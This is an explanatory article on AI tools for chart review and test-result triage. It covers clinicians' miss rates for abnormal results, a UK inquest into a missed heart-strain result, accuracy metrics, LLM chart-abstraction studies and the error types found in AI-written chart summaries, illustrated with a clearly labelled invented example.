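# AI in chart review and test-result triage, and the role of clinician judgement

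## What are chart review and test-result triage, and how often do they fail?

Chart review means reading a patient's record, or chart, to answer a question, prepare for a visit or decide whether the patient meets a criterion, such as eligibility for an operation. Test-result triage means deciding whether each incoming result needs action, how soon and by whom. Clinicians do both jobs in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' notes, orders, results and messages. The EHR's inbox is the queue of results, messages and alerts for a clinician to review.

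The two jobs take up a large part of a physician's day. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) analysed the software logs of 200,081 American outpatient physicians from November 2021 to April 2022. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the average physician spent 5.8 hours in the EHR, including 1.1 hours on chart review and 0.8 hours in the inbox. Primary care doctors spent about 50% more time than average in the inbox. The logging software stops counting after five seconds without a keystroke or mouse movement, so it probably undercounts time spent reading.

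AI systems now do parts of both jobs. Many use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text, so they can work with clinical notes and imaging reports as well as numbers. A system has a "clinician in the loop" if a clinician reviews its output before it affects care. The term covers both doctors who read every result alongside the AI's suggestion and doctors who see only the results the AI picks out. To judge either arrangement, it helps to know how often clinicians miss things without AI.

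### The path of a blood test

Suppose a general practitioner (GP) sees a breathless patient and orders a blood test for heart failure. In *Results management* (2022), MDDUS, a British medical defence organisation, warns practices that a required action can drop out at any point between the order and the follow-up. The main steps are these:

1. The patient has the blood taken. Some never do. According to Medical Xpress' *Primary care loop closure low across all test types* (2023), Anthony Zhong of Harvard Medical School and colleagues checked the tests and referrals that clinicians had ordered at 4,133 visits from March 2020 onwards. Completion rates were low for every type of test, and worse after telehealth visits.
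2. The laboratory measures the sample and compares the value with its reference range, the span it treats as normal. A value outside the range should get an abnormal flag. Sometimes it gets none.
3. The result travels to the practice's EHR, which has to show the flag. NHS England (2026), which leads the health service in England, told a coroner that the current message format carries a marker for abnormal values "in most cases". Making that marker visible is up to the company that supplies the practice's software.
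4. The result lands in an inbox, normally that of the clinician who ordered the test. If that person is away, somebody has to cover. Powell, Sittig and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, went through investigations of delayed diagnoses at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. In one case biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave and nobody was covering. In another, a covering clinician received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result.
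5. A clinician reads the result and decides what to do. One clinician in the VA investigations processed a batch of results all at once, overlooked a positive stool test and so never ordered the colonoscopy.
6. Somebody tells the patient. UK practices generally rely on patients to contact them for results, according to the surveys and focus groups cited in *‘I guess I’ll wait to hear’*, and they tend to lack a fail-safe for patients who don't.
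7. The follow-up takes place, whether that is a repeat test, a prescription or a specialist appointment. A clinician can write "refer" in the chart and the referral can still go unsent.

Step 5 depends heavily on steps 2 and 3, because many clinicians do not sort the inbox themselves. *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* reports interviews with 11 primary care clinicians at MedStar Health, an American hospital group. Most looked first at a section for urgent items, where colleagues could send critical laboratory values. Six of the 11 did not prioritise the rest of the inbox. They would have to deal with every message eventually, so they worked from top to bottom or bottom to top, which means that a serious result without a flag waits its turn among the other messages.

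### Chart review before a visit

Chart review follows a less fixed sequence. Before the breathless patient comes back, the GP opens the chart and reads the last note to see what the visit is for. The GP then checks any results that have arrived since, the medication list, the list of known problems and any letters from specialists, and works out what needs doing today. Each of these steps can fail too. The medication list may be out of date, an old note may repeat a diagnosis that a specialist has since ruled out, or the GP may not have time to open the part of the chart that contains the one important letter.

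Clinicians usually have little time for chart review. For *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, Deeds, Hagan and colleagues (2025) watched 23 VA clinicians over a shared screen during 211 visits in 2020 and 2021. Chart review took an average of 2.8 minutes during each in-person visit, plus a total of about ten minutes between visits over a half-day session. In a survey on heart failure care, *Physicians’ Use of Electronic Health Record Data Elements and Decision Support Tools*, 58% of cardiologists and 64% of general physicians said they spent three to ten minutes in the EHR before a visit.

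A complex chart takes longer than five minutes to review. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, 29 physicians took an average of 24 minutes and 20 seconds to review a complex case, with times ranging from nine minutes to nearly 57. The comparison is loose because they reviewed set cases chosen for their difficulty, but it suggests that a clinician with five minutes reads a complex chart selectively.

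It is much less clear how often selective reading leads to a missed fact. Holmgren and Deeds and their colleagues measured how long chart review took, but not how well clinicians did it. Researchers have counted failures in handling test results.

### How often results go astray

The most detailed count comes from the VA medical centre in Houston, where Singh, Arora and colleagues (2007), in *Communication Outcomes of Critical Imaging Results in a Computerized Notification System*, tracked alerts about abnormal outpatient scans and X-rays from March to May 2006. When radiologists saw a major new abnormality or a suspected cancer, they added a code to the report that sent an alert to the clinician who had ordered the test. Clicking on the alert counted as acknowledging it. The 20,680 imaging tests led to 1,017 alerts. Clinicians left 368 of these unacknowledged, excluding alerts for patients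 who were soon admitted to hospital.

Clinicians did not click on 36% of the alerts, but in most of these cases they responded to the result anyway. Singh and colleagues read all 368 charts and found a clinician's response in 293. In 65 of those, the first recorded response came when the patient returned for a visit. Of the 75 patients with no recorded response, 23 were already getting the right care. The researchers phoned the clinicians responsible for the other 52 about four weeks after the alert. Seven knew about the result, 40 did not, and five could not be reached. The researchers counted the last two groups, 45 patients, as lost to follow-up. The radiologist had suspected a new cancer in 33 of them.

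So about 4% of alerts were lost, but this figure may be too low. Singh and colleagues did not follow up the 615 alerts that clinicians had acknowledged, and they could not see abnormal reports that a radiologist had failed to code. Singh's team later examined another set of VA imaging alerts, from November 2007 to June 2008, this time including acknowledged ones. InformationWeek's *Electronic Medical Alerts Don't Guarantee Timely Response* reported that 92 of these 1,196 alerts, or nearly 8%, led to no timely follow-up.

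The figure was similar for laboratory alerts. Between May and December 2008, VA researchers tracked 1,163 alerts for strikingly abnormal values on four blood tests, including a positive hepatitis C antibody and a very high prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a marker for prostate cancer). After 30 days, 79 alerts (6.8%) had not led to the follow-up they needed. Clinicians had opened about 67 of the 79. The failure rate was 6.4% for opened alerts and 10.1% for unopened ones, a difference that could be due to chance. An opened alert is therefore poor evidence that someone has dealt with the result. Alerts that pointed to a new diagnosis, presumably the most useful kind, were also far more likely to go without timely follow-up than alerts about a condition the clinicians already knew of.

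*‘Information overload’ may cause missed EHR alerts* (I.M. Matters, 2013) describes a 2010 survey of VA primary care clinicians, in which 2,590 of the 5,001 invited replied. They reported a median of 63 alerts a day. About 70% said they got more alerts than they could manage effectively, and 30% said that in the past year they had missed a result in a way that delayed a patient's care. All of these data are self-reported. Clinicians who felt they got more alerts than they could manage had roughly double the odds of reporting missed results. The number of alerts they reported, which is the usual explanation for missed results, did not predict them. The researchers concluded that cutting the number of alerts might not be enough by itself.

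The University of Bristol's *Study shows how patient safety could be enhanced through blood test management* summarises a UK audit in which GPs at 57 practices reviewed their own practices' records for 2,572 patients who had blood tests in April 2021. They disagreed with the original clinician's decision in 10.1% of cases, partly in 7.1% and fully in 3.0%. Where the original clinician had specified an action, such as booking an appointment, the chart showed that it took place 89.7% of the time. Patient Safety Learning's *Patient safety in actioning and communicating blood test results in primary care* (2024) reports that this rate ranged from 45.2% to 100% across practices. For 47% of all patients, and 30.6% of those with an abnormal result, the auditors found no record that anyone had told them the result.

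A 10% disagreement between two GPs is not a 10% error rate, since the second GP may be wrong. Unrecorded phone calls count as no communication. Practices that volunteer for an audit like this may also be better organised than most. Serious harm was rare. In the 117 cases where the specified action had not happened or the chart was unclear, the auditors judged two patients to be at high risk of harm and found one who had come to harm.

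Most of these baselines are old, and the VA has published newer ones. *Adherence to National Guidelines for Timeliness of Test Results Communication to Patients* (Meyer, Scott and Singh, 2022) used a random sample of 20,156 results from all 141 VA facilities between October 2018 and September 2019. VA policy gives clinicians seven days to tell a patient about an abnormal result that needs action and 14 days for any other result. Clinicians met the seven-day deadline for 70.8% of abnormal results, with rates at individual facilities from 45.5% to 93.9%. In a separate survey of 213,464 patients, 8.2% said nobody ever followed up to give them their results.

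Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues (2024) report the highest figures in *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results*. They ran automated searches of VA records from 2006 to 2019 for abnormal results that can point to cancer, and looked for the expected next step, such as a colonoscopy within 60 days of a positive stool test. The average share of results without timely follow-up ranged from 24.7% for a liver cancer marker to 56.0% for blood counts suggesting iron-deficiency anaemia. Rajan and colleagues call these cases "potentially missed" because nobody read the charts to confirm them. In earlier checks, 56% to 82% of the cases these searches flagged were real misses. The averages also give a small rural clinic the same weight as a large hospital.

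The spread from 4% to 56% comes mostly from differences in definition. The low figure counts clinicians who did not know about a scan result after four weeks; the high one counts patients whose record shows no colonoscopy or specialist care within 60 days. *‘I guess I’ll wait to hear’* cites a review of American studies with an even wider range, in which 6.8% to 62% of laboratory tests had no follow-up. Nearly all the American counts described here come from one health system and one group of researchers around Singh, and none of these counts extends beyond 2021. It seems safe to say that clinicians working without AI fail to act in time on at least several per cent of clearly abnormal results. A more exact figure would have to be specific to a test, a deadline and a clinic.

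### The death of Stephen Rhodes

A British case shows how a clinician can miss an abnormal result during the review meant to catch it. In September 2024 Stephen Rhodes, a delivery driver in his sixties, saw his GP about increasing breathlessness. The GP ordered blood tests, including NT-proBNP, a substance that rises when the heart is under strain. The coroner, Zafar Siddique, described what followed in *Stephen Rhodes* (2026). Mr Rhodes's NT-proBNP level was 3,473, when normal for his age is below 400, and the laboratory advised referral to a specialist and a heart scan within two weeks. A clinician at the practice filed the results, believing they were normal. Mr Rhodes collapsed at work on 11 March 2025 and died. He had a narrowed aortic valve, and Siddique put the risk of surgery to replace it at 1–2%. The inquest's conclusion was natural causes contributed to by neglect.

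The GP who gave evidence could not fully explain the error, but said that the practice could receive several hundred reports a day and suggested that the abnormal value had not been on the front page or in red. In its reply to the coroner, Quarry Bank Medical Centre (2026) explained that a filter in its EHR separated results with a laboratory flag, for a clinician to act on, from those without, for filing as normal. The laboratory did not flag raised NT-proBNP values at the time, so Mr Rhodes's result was sorted with the normal results, even though it came with written advice to refer him. A clinician other than the one who had ordered the test then filed it.

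People disagree about what was at fault. Siddique's first concern was that the GP had not scrutinised the results adequately. The practice also identified this as the primary cause in its own review, but in its letter it mainly blames the missing flag. Siddique suggested that NHS England review its guidance on how laboratories flag abnormal results. NHS England replied that the format and display of results are primarily a matter for the companies that supply laboratory and GP software, and that it is promoting a new message standard and more uniform flagging.

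The laboratory now flags raised NT-proBNP, after the practice wrote to it in March 2025. In February 2026 the practice also introduced an AI triage system called MY bot, which separates results that need action from those that do not. According to the practice, MY bot would not have flagged Mr Rhodes's result either, because the laboratory had put no alert on it. The laboratory's change therefore does more than MY bot to prevent this kind of error.

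### Four measures of accuracy

Anyone comparing a flagging tool with these baselines needs four numbers. Take 1,000 incoming results, of which 50 need action, and a tool that sorts them like this:

| | Needs action | Needs no action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of results needing action that the tool flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of results needing no action that it leaves unflagged, here 760 of 950, or 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged results that need action, here 45 of 235, or about 19%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged results that need no action, here 760 of 765, or 99.3%.

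The same tool can look excellent or poor depending on which metric its maker reports. This tool has an NPV of 99.3%, but one that never flagged anything would have an NPV of 95% on these 1,000 results, because 950 of them need no action. Four out of five of the tool's flags are false alarms, and clinicians who see that many learn to stop reading alerts.

PPV and NPV also change with the share of results that need action. If only 10 of the 1,000 needed action, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 207 flags, of which 9 were correct, a PPV of about 4%. If 200 needed action, the PPV would rise to 53%. A PPV or NPV measured in a hospital with many sick patients therefore does not apply to a GP practice where most results are normal.

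In Rajan and colleagues' searches, 56% to 82% of hits were correct. This is also a PPV, which allows a rough correction of their figures. Multiplying the lowest average by the lowest PPV and the highest by the highest gives a true share of missed follow-ups of roughly 14% to 46%, assuming that the searches found nearly all of them.

If a clinician still reads all 1,000 results, starting with the flagged ones, they may still catch the five that were missed. If the clinician sees only the 235 flagged results, nobody looks at those five until the patients come back.

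All four numbers also depend on a reference standard, which is a judgement, usually made by a panel of expert reviewers, about which results needed action. In the UK audit, one GP disagreed at least partly with another about one case in ten, so a different panel might well have found 45 or 60 results needing action instead of 50. The same tool would then have received different scores.

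## Which of these tasks suit AI assistance?

The same LLM can answer one question about a chart almost perfectly and get another question about that chart wrong most of the time. So it is more useful to ask which tasks suit AI than whether AI is good at chart review. Five tests help to sort them:

1. Someone has written down the criteria. If the rule exists only in a clinician's head, the LLM has to guess it.
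2. The record contains the data. An LLM can't find a colonoscopy that another hospital performed and never reported, and it may give an answer anyway.
3. A person can quickly check the answer against its source. If checking takes as long as the task itself, AI saves no time, and a busy clinician may skip the check.
4. Someone can reverse a mistake before it does harm. A clinician can delete a wrong sentence from a draft in seconds, but it is hard to take back a letter telling a patient that a scan was clear.
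5. A missed case has a second chance of coming to light. A false alarm shows itself when somebody looks into it, whereas a missed case gives nobody a reason to look.

Written criteria and complete data affect how often the AI is wrong. The other tests concern how likely a person is to notice an error and how much harm it does before then.

### Copying facts into a registry

The best evidence on the first test comes from registry abstraction, the copying of defined facts from charts into a database that tracks the quality of care. Trained abstractors usually do this by hand. According to *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, American hospital registrars process hundreds of cancer cases a year, and each case takes several hours. Registries are also good for evaluating an LLM because they have a written definition for every question.

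Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, used a heart registry run by the American College of Cardiology. Two certified abstractors independently answered 232 questions about 25 patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the heart or its arteries, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. An LLM received the same questions, with the registry's definition and an instruction to answer only when confident. For most questions it saw only the kinds of document that abstractors considered relevant, such as heart ultrasound reports for a question about pumping function.

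The two abstractors agreed about 98% of the time. The LLM matched their consensus exactly in 87% of cases and partly in another 2%. Over the 157 questions with at least 20 answers each, its mean accuracy was 91.5%, so it made several times as many errors as either abstractor. Its accuracy ranged from 100% on 61 of those questions to 12% on the worst one.

Before anyone looked at the LLM's answers, the abstractors had sorted the questions into six categories, according to how much ambiguity and clinical reasoning each involved:

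| Category | Sample question | Number of questions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | Did the patient go home on a particular drug? | 62 | 96.1% |
| Presence of a condition | Does the patient have diabetes? | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative | What is the patient's date of birth? | 18 | 93.7% |
| Laboratory value or measurement | What was the haemoglobin level? | 10 | 90.1% |
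| Clinical interpretation | Why did the patient need the catheterisation? | 22 | 76.6% |
| Event timing | When did the patient arrive at the hospital? | 4 | 62.0% |

The LLM gave the correct reason for the catheterisation for three patients out of 25 (12%). That question requires combining the symptoms, the heart tracing, a series of blood tests and the notes, then picking one code from a list. The LLM got the arrival time right for five patients out of 25. The triage note, the ambulance handover and the nursing intake can each give a different time.

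The average score for event timing depends heavily on one question. The LLM scored 20% on arrival time and 60%, 80% and 88% on the other three questions. Without arrival time, the average would be 76%, about the same as for clinical interpretation. For three of the four questions, the LLM also received the whole record instead of a selection, so the amount of text may have contributed to the errors.

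Other work does suggest that timing is hard for LLMs. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes a system that builds timelines from mental health records. Human reviewers found at least one timing error in 50 of 52 notes, and 608 errors in total. In 151 of these, the system had linked a pre-admission medicine to the hospital stay. A second LLM, used as a checker, missed nearly all errors of this type.

### Are the hard questions hard for people too?

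Matheson and colleagues think a low score means that the documents conflict, and that a person can usually reconcile them by thinking the case through. A low score could instead mean that the question has no single right answer, but they doubt this because the abstractors would then have disagreed far more often than they did.

The researchers did not record agreement by category, but their totals can be used to estimate a rough limit on disagreement. Two per cent of 4,214 answers is about 84 disagreements. Even if all of these were among the roughly 630 answers on interpretation and timing, the abstractors would still have agreed on about 87% of them. The LLM averaged about 74% on the same questions, so ambiguity can't explain the whole gap for these categories. It could still explain the results on the worst questions, arrival time and the reason for the catheterisation, because these had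 only 50 answers in total, fewer than the 84 disagreements.

The LLM declined to answer only 0.2% of the time on medication and event flags and 4.9% of the time on event timing. This is a practical problem because its wrong answers looked like its right ones. If it had left the hard questions blank, staff would have known where to spend their time.

All of these accuracy figures come from 25 patients at one hospital. Another hospital took part only in a three-patient pilot, which the researchers used to match documents to questions. Matheson and Castillo work for Carta Healthcare, the company that conducted the study and supplied the abstractors, and the two senior authors advise it. A company that employs abstractors may benefit from a finding that they beat an LLM, so it would be good for an independent group to repeat the comparison. Newer models may do better. The researchers used Claude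 Sonnet 4.6 for the more complex questions and the older, smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 for the simpler ones, which probably made the gap between easy and hard questions look smaller than it is.

### Higher scores on stroke reports

Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, report a better result. They tested 22 LLMs on 2,416 thrombectomy reports from three hospitals in the Brown University Health network. Thrombectomy is a procedure to remove a clot, in this case from an artery in the brain. The best model was 94.8% accurate across eight items, such as which artery was blocked and whether the doctor had placed a stent. *Llama 3.1 405B Is Comparable to GPT-4 for Extraction of Data*, an earlier paper on German thrombectomy reports, gives similar figures of 93.5% for one model and 94.0% for another.

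The score was higher mainly because the task was easier. The LLM had to read one report per patient, and the hospitals followed a standard format. Zhong and colleagues also chose items that the hospitals recorded consistently. This excluded time measurements, such as the time from the first puncture to restored blood flow, which were the kind of question on which the registry model did worst.

The two studies roughly agree on comparable questions. Zhong and colleagues found accuracy above 94% for whether the patient had received a stent or a clot-dissolving drug, close to the 96% for the registry's flags. Accuracy fell to between 85% and 87% for the site of the blockage and the stroke severity score, where the reports' wording was less direct.

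The scoring differed too. Zhong and colleagues counted an item only if staff had recorded an answer and their best model had produced a valid one, which probably helped the models. But hospital staff without formal clinical training provided the reference standard, so some staff errors counted against the models. A panel of physicians and medical students reviewed 20 disagreements for each item and mostly sided with the best model. The exception was balloon widening of an artery inside the skull, where the staff were right in 19 of the 20 cases.

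That exception also shows that high accuracy can mean little when an event is rare. Staff had recorded the balloon procedure in only 43 of the 2,416 patients, so a model that always answered "no" would have agreed with about 98% of the recorded answers. Accuracy on the registry's event flags may also have been inflated, because most complications of catheterisation are uncommon.

### Criteria that nobody has written down

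Wihl, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports*, measured how much written rules in the prompt help LLMs identify ten findings in German brain scan reports. The rules covered borderline cases, including some on which human readers had disagreed. For example, an old stroke does not count as a new one. In 100 consecutive reports, the rules raised GPT-4o's positive predictive value (PPV) from 83% to 95%, while its sensitivity stayed at about 98%. Without the rules, the model also counted findings that the researchers wanted to exclude. When they reduced the randomness in the model's output, the rules raised PPV by less, from 86% to 93%, and that difference could be due to chance.

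Writing the rules for a chart review can be the hard part. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, spent eight months with seven cancer research teams who wanted to use an LLM for their chart reviews. Only two of the 14 tasks worked without significant revision. One doctor expected cancer stage to be simple to extract, but it was among the hardest items because it changes over time and different specialists describe it differently. Another doctor took the date of diagnosis only from tissue samples because doctors' notes were sometimes wrong, a rule an LLM won't follow unless somebody thinks to mention it.

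Listing the reasons patients had not had a colonoscopy worked almost immediately, although it sounded like a harder task. The LLM also identified one patient's address as temporary housing. This seems to conflict with the registry results, where interpretation scored badly. One likely reason is that the LLM could answer in free text instead of choosing a single code. The teams also relied on spot checks to judge the output, so an incomplete list could easily have passed.

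### Data outside the record

Some facts are not in the chart. One of the doctors working with Sivaraman and colleagues said notes often don't state how fit a patient is, and students learn to infer it from mentions of a walking aid or a nursing home. More often, the facts are in the chart but not in the part the AI reads.

Follow-up after a colonoscopy is a good example. Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis*, built a tool that recommends when a patient should return after polyp removal. An LLM extracts the number, size and type of polyps from the colonoscopy and laboratory reports. Ordinary code then applies the British guideline, which, for instance, puts a patient with five precancerous polyps in the high-risk group. The LLM never makes the recommendation, so a clinician can see whether an error came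 from the extraction or the rule. The tool's recommendations were 96% accurate on 100 cases at one NHS trust and 93% on 100 at another.

A specialist read the full records of 127 patients. For 32 of them, a quarter, the tool's guideline was the wrong one to apply because follow-up depended on something else, such as bowel cancer or inflammatory bowel disease. Zecevic and colleagues excluded these patients from the comparison with routine care. Among the other 95, the tool agreed with the specialist in 88 cases, and the hospital's actual bookings agreed in 75. The tool's advantage therefore applies only to patients whom someone has already identified as suitable for it.

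### How long checking takes

An imperfect LLM can be useful if people can check its answers quickly. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* reports that having people verify an LLM's answers was faster and more accurate than fully manual review. According to *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, an LLM reduced the time for one common abstraction task by more than 90% and found an outcome that the human reviewers had missed. The cancer researchers particularly liked being able to jump from an answer to the passage it came from.

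AI drafting doesn't necessarily save time on longer documents. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians reviewed 24 AI drafts of reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were keeping to their treatment. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work but did not report a significant time saving. They were responsible for the whole report, so they checked all of it. Links to sources don't help physicians find omissions either, because the links are attached only to statements in the draft.

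### Reversing mistakes and finding missed cases

Registry abstraction can tolerate mistakes because a wrong arrival time only distorts a statistic, and staff can correct it before the hospital submits its data. Mistakes in patient care can also leave time for correction, depending on the direction of the error. If a tool recommends an unnecessary colonoscopy in three years, staff have that long to cancel it, but if it wrongly recommends no colonoscopy, there is no appointment for them to question. Zecevic and colleagues found that their tool would have left two of the 95 patients without a colonoscopy they needed, compared with seven under the hospital's own bookings.

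A second check for missed results protects patients only if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. Stephen Rhodes's practice now has an AI triage system as well as its EHR filter, but the practice says neither would have caught his unflagged result. A patient's phone call to ask about a result is a better safeguard here because it does not depend on the flag.

### The tests applied to eight tasks

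The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements. The last two tasks are rated as if the AI acts alone, and the others as if a clinician sees the output before it affects care.

| Task | Written criteria? | Data in the record? | Quick to check? | Reversible in time? | Second chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the date of the last colonoscopy | Yes | Usually, unless it took place elsewhere | Yes, in one report | Usually | Often, at a later visit |
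| Writing a pre-visit summary | No, relevance depends on the visit | Mostly | Statements yes, omissions no | Usually | If the patient mentions it or the clinician opens the chart |
| Screening charts against a protocol | Yes | Varies | Yes, with links to the evidence | Yes for false alarms | If clinicians keep referring patients as before |
| Sorting results by urgency | Partly | Partly | Yes | If the wait is short | If a clinician reads every result |
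| Extracting a follow-up recommendation from an imaging report | Mostly | Yes | Yes, in a sentence or two | Usually | If the clinician also reads the report |
| Drafting a comment on a result | Partly | Partly | Yes | Until someone sends it | If the clinician also reads the result |
| Closing a normal result | Partly | Partly | Yes, but nobody looks | Rarely | If the patient asks or has another test |
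| Deciding that an abnormal result needs no action | Rarely | Often not | No | Rarely | If the patient comes back |

Finding a patient's last colonoscopy suits AI assistance, even though LLMs struggle with timing, because the procedure normally has its own dated report and knowing the day is precise enough. The task is harder if the only record is a note saying "colonoscopy about three years ago", so a good tool would show whether the date came from the report or from someone's recollection.

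AI is suited to screening charts against a protocol, for example to find candidates for surgery, when a clinician confirms each candidate and the usual referrals continue. Without those referrals, a patient the AI misses may never reach a surgeon.

AI can use the same prediction to sort test results and to close normal ones. A mistake in sorting delays the reading of a result, but a mistake in closing prevents it, so an error rate that is acceptable for sorting may be far too high for closing.

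Of these tasks, AI is least suited to deciding that an abnormal result needs no action. The right answer can depend on how the patient feels this week, what they want, or whether a specialist already knows about the problem, and none of this may be in the chart. The UK audit showed that clinicians also disagree about such decisions. AI can still help by finding the previous values and the specialist's last letter, which are both easy to check.

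## How does AI summarise a patient's chart, and what does it get wrong?

Pre-visit summaries are hard to check for omissions, but clinicians still ask for them. At Stanford Medicine, an academic hospital group in California, clinicians can use a tool called ChatEHR to ask an LLM about a patient's chart. Stanford opened it to about 7,000 physicians, nurse practitioners and similar staff in September 2025, and they used it in about 23,000 sessions over the next three months. About 30% of clinicians' requests are for summaries. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool works and estimates how often its summaries are wrong.

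### From chart to summary

Suppose a doctor opens ChatEHR before a visit and asks for a summary. The tool works in five steps, and each of them can lose something:

1. The doctor chooses which types of data to include and how far back to go. The menu includes notes, laboratory results, diagnostic reports, medication orders and records from other hospitals. The LLM receives nothing outside this selection. Only a third of sessions used every type of data. Often that will be sensible, since a question about last week's blood tests doesn't need ten years of notes. But a doctor who selects the past 12 months won't hear about an operation three years ago.
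2. ChatEHR collects the data and assembles most of it in a standard format. Most answers arrive in under 20 seconds. Large records can take up to 50, and about two-thirds of that time goes on assembly. A fact drops out here if it is in a form that the tool can't collect. Once ChatEHR included records from other hospitals, users soon expected scanned documents as well. Outside records can matter a great deal. One user described a biopsy that almost 70 stains had failed to identify, until ChatEHR found another hospital's diagnosis, which led to a definite answer.
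3. ChatEHR fits the record into the LLM's context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can process at once. The unit of length is the token, a word or part of a word. About two-thirds of requests involved more than 120,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and the largest records reach 20 million. If a record is too long, ChatEHR splits it into chunks, sends them to the LLM in parallel and combines the answers. This can hide a pattern that spans two chunks. If one contains the start of a new drug and another contains a fall in kidney function a month later, neither partial answer may connect them.
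4. ChatEHR adds the doctor's request to a standing set of instructions, called the system prompt. Under these instructions, the LLM should use only facts from the patient's notes and admit when it can't find an answer. Stanford chose the wording from three versions, after a physician scored the answers that each produced to five questions about ten patients. Those questions concerned diagnosis, findings and treatment plans, so they were a weak test of summaries. The request itself can also be too vague. "Summarise this patient's history" doesn't reveal whether the visit is about a knee or a kidney, and the LLM has to guess what matters.
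5. The LLM writes its answer. It can leave out a fact that was in the text it received, or change one. When Shah and colleagues wrote their paper, ChatEHR did not yet link its statements to their sources, although Stanford planned to add links. A doctor who doubted a statement had to look for the passage in the chart.

The doctor sees only the finished summary, so they can't tell whether a missing fact fell outside the chosen dates or the LLM left it out.

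Knowing a summary's purpose in advance can help with the fourth step, but not reliably. In 2024 Stanford tested two fixed automations, in which developers set the prompt, the data and the output format beforehand. One summarised the histories of 29 patients for three physicians at an ear, nose and throat clinic, and about two-thirds of its summaries were usable. The other drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses caring for patients with chest pain, and only one in eight was usable.

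Penn Medicine, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, has built source links into its AI tool, Chart Hero. Otto (2026), in *New AI tool helps doctors to sift and synthesize patient data*, reports that the tool ties every statement to data in the chart and lets clinicians open the source with one click. Penn is also testing a second AI system that audits the output. According to Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero*, more than 50 people were testing the tool in January 2026, it had produced over 1,000 outputs in its first three months, and 68% of feedback was positive. Penn does not appear to have published an error rate.

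Source links speed up checking, but they can mislead when the source is out of date. Scout, a similar tool at Duke University in North Carolina, also links each statement to the record. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, reports that one of the two main kinds of error was a statement based on old information that a newer note contradicted. A doctor who followed the link would have found a passage that seemed to confirm the statement.

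### One summary, six errors

Shah and colleagues divide unsupported claims in a summary into hallucinations, which have no basis in the record, and inaccuracies, which the record contradicts. An omission is a relevant fact that the summary leaves out. Most of the errors they reviewed from a pilot in July 2025 were of four types. The LLM put events in the wrong order, confused numbers such as laboratory values, attributed an action to the wrong person, or misunderstood the purpose of a workup (a set of tests to investigate a problem), for example by mistaking a lung workup for a heart workup.

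Here is an invented summary for a GP who is about to see a patient with a cough:

> Mrs Khan, 68, developed a dry cough after starting ramipril for high blood pressure in March. Her potassium level was 4.9 in June. Her cardiologist stopped her amlodipine because of swollen ankles. She is waiting for a chest CT scan to investigate possible heart disease. Her cardiology follow-up is on 14 September.

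Each sentence contains one error, and the summary also leaves out an important fact:

| Summary | Record | Error | Could it change care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cough began after she started ramipril | It began in January, two months earlier | Inaccuracy: order of events | Yes. Ramipril can cause a cough, so the GP may change the drug and stop looking for another cause |
| Potassium was 4.9 | It was 5.9 | Inaccuracy: number | Yes. A level of 5.9 is too high, and ramipril can raise it further |
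| The cardiologist stopped amlodipine | The practice's pharmacist stopped it | Inaccuracy: who did what | Probably not, though a GP may hesitate to reverse a specialist's decision |
| The CT scan is to investigate heart disease | It is to check a spot on her lung | Inaccuracy: purpose of a workup | Yes. If another test shows a healthy heart, the GP may cancel the scan |
| She has a cardiology appointment | The record contains no appointment | Hallucination | Yes, if she needs one, because nobody will book it |
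| Nothing | In May she told a nurse she had coughed up blood | Omission | Yes. Together with the spot on her lung, this calls for urgent tests for cancer |

Omitting the nurse's note is probably the most dangerous error here, and the summary's first sentence makes it worse by giving a harmless explanation for the cough. A GP could catch the wrong potassium level by opening the June blood test, but nothing in the summary would prompt them to look for the note.

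Real summaries contain similar errors. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams et al., 2025), reviewers compared an LLM's summaries with the original notes. One summary reported a positive result on a bedside eye-movement test for dizzy patients when the result was negative. Another reported a pelvic CT scan as normal when it was not. In 11 cases the LLM made up details of outpatient follow-up, such as appointments with specialists not mentioned in the note.

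### Counting unsupported claims

A clinician can find errors like these by comparing a summary with the chart line by line, but that takes too long for thousands of summaries. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to automate the comparison. The system first uses an LLM to break the summary into single claims. The first sentence about Mrs Khan would become something like "Mrs Khan has a dry cough", "Mrs Khan started ramipril in March" and "The cough began after Mrs Khan started ramipril". Only the last claim is wrong, so splitting the sentence shows where the error is.

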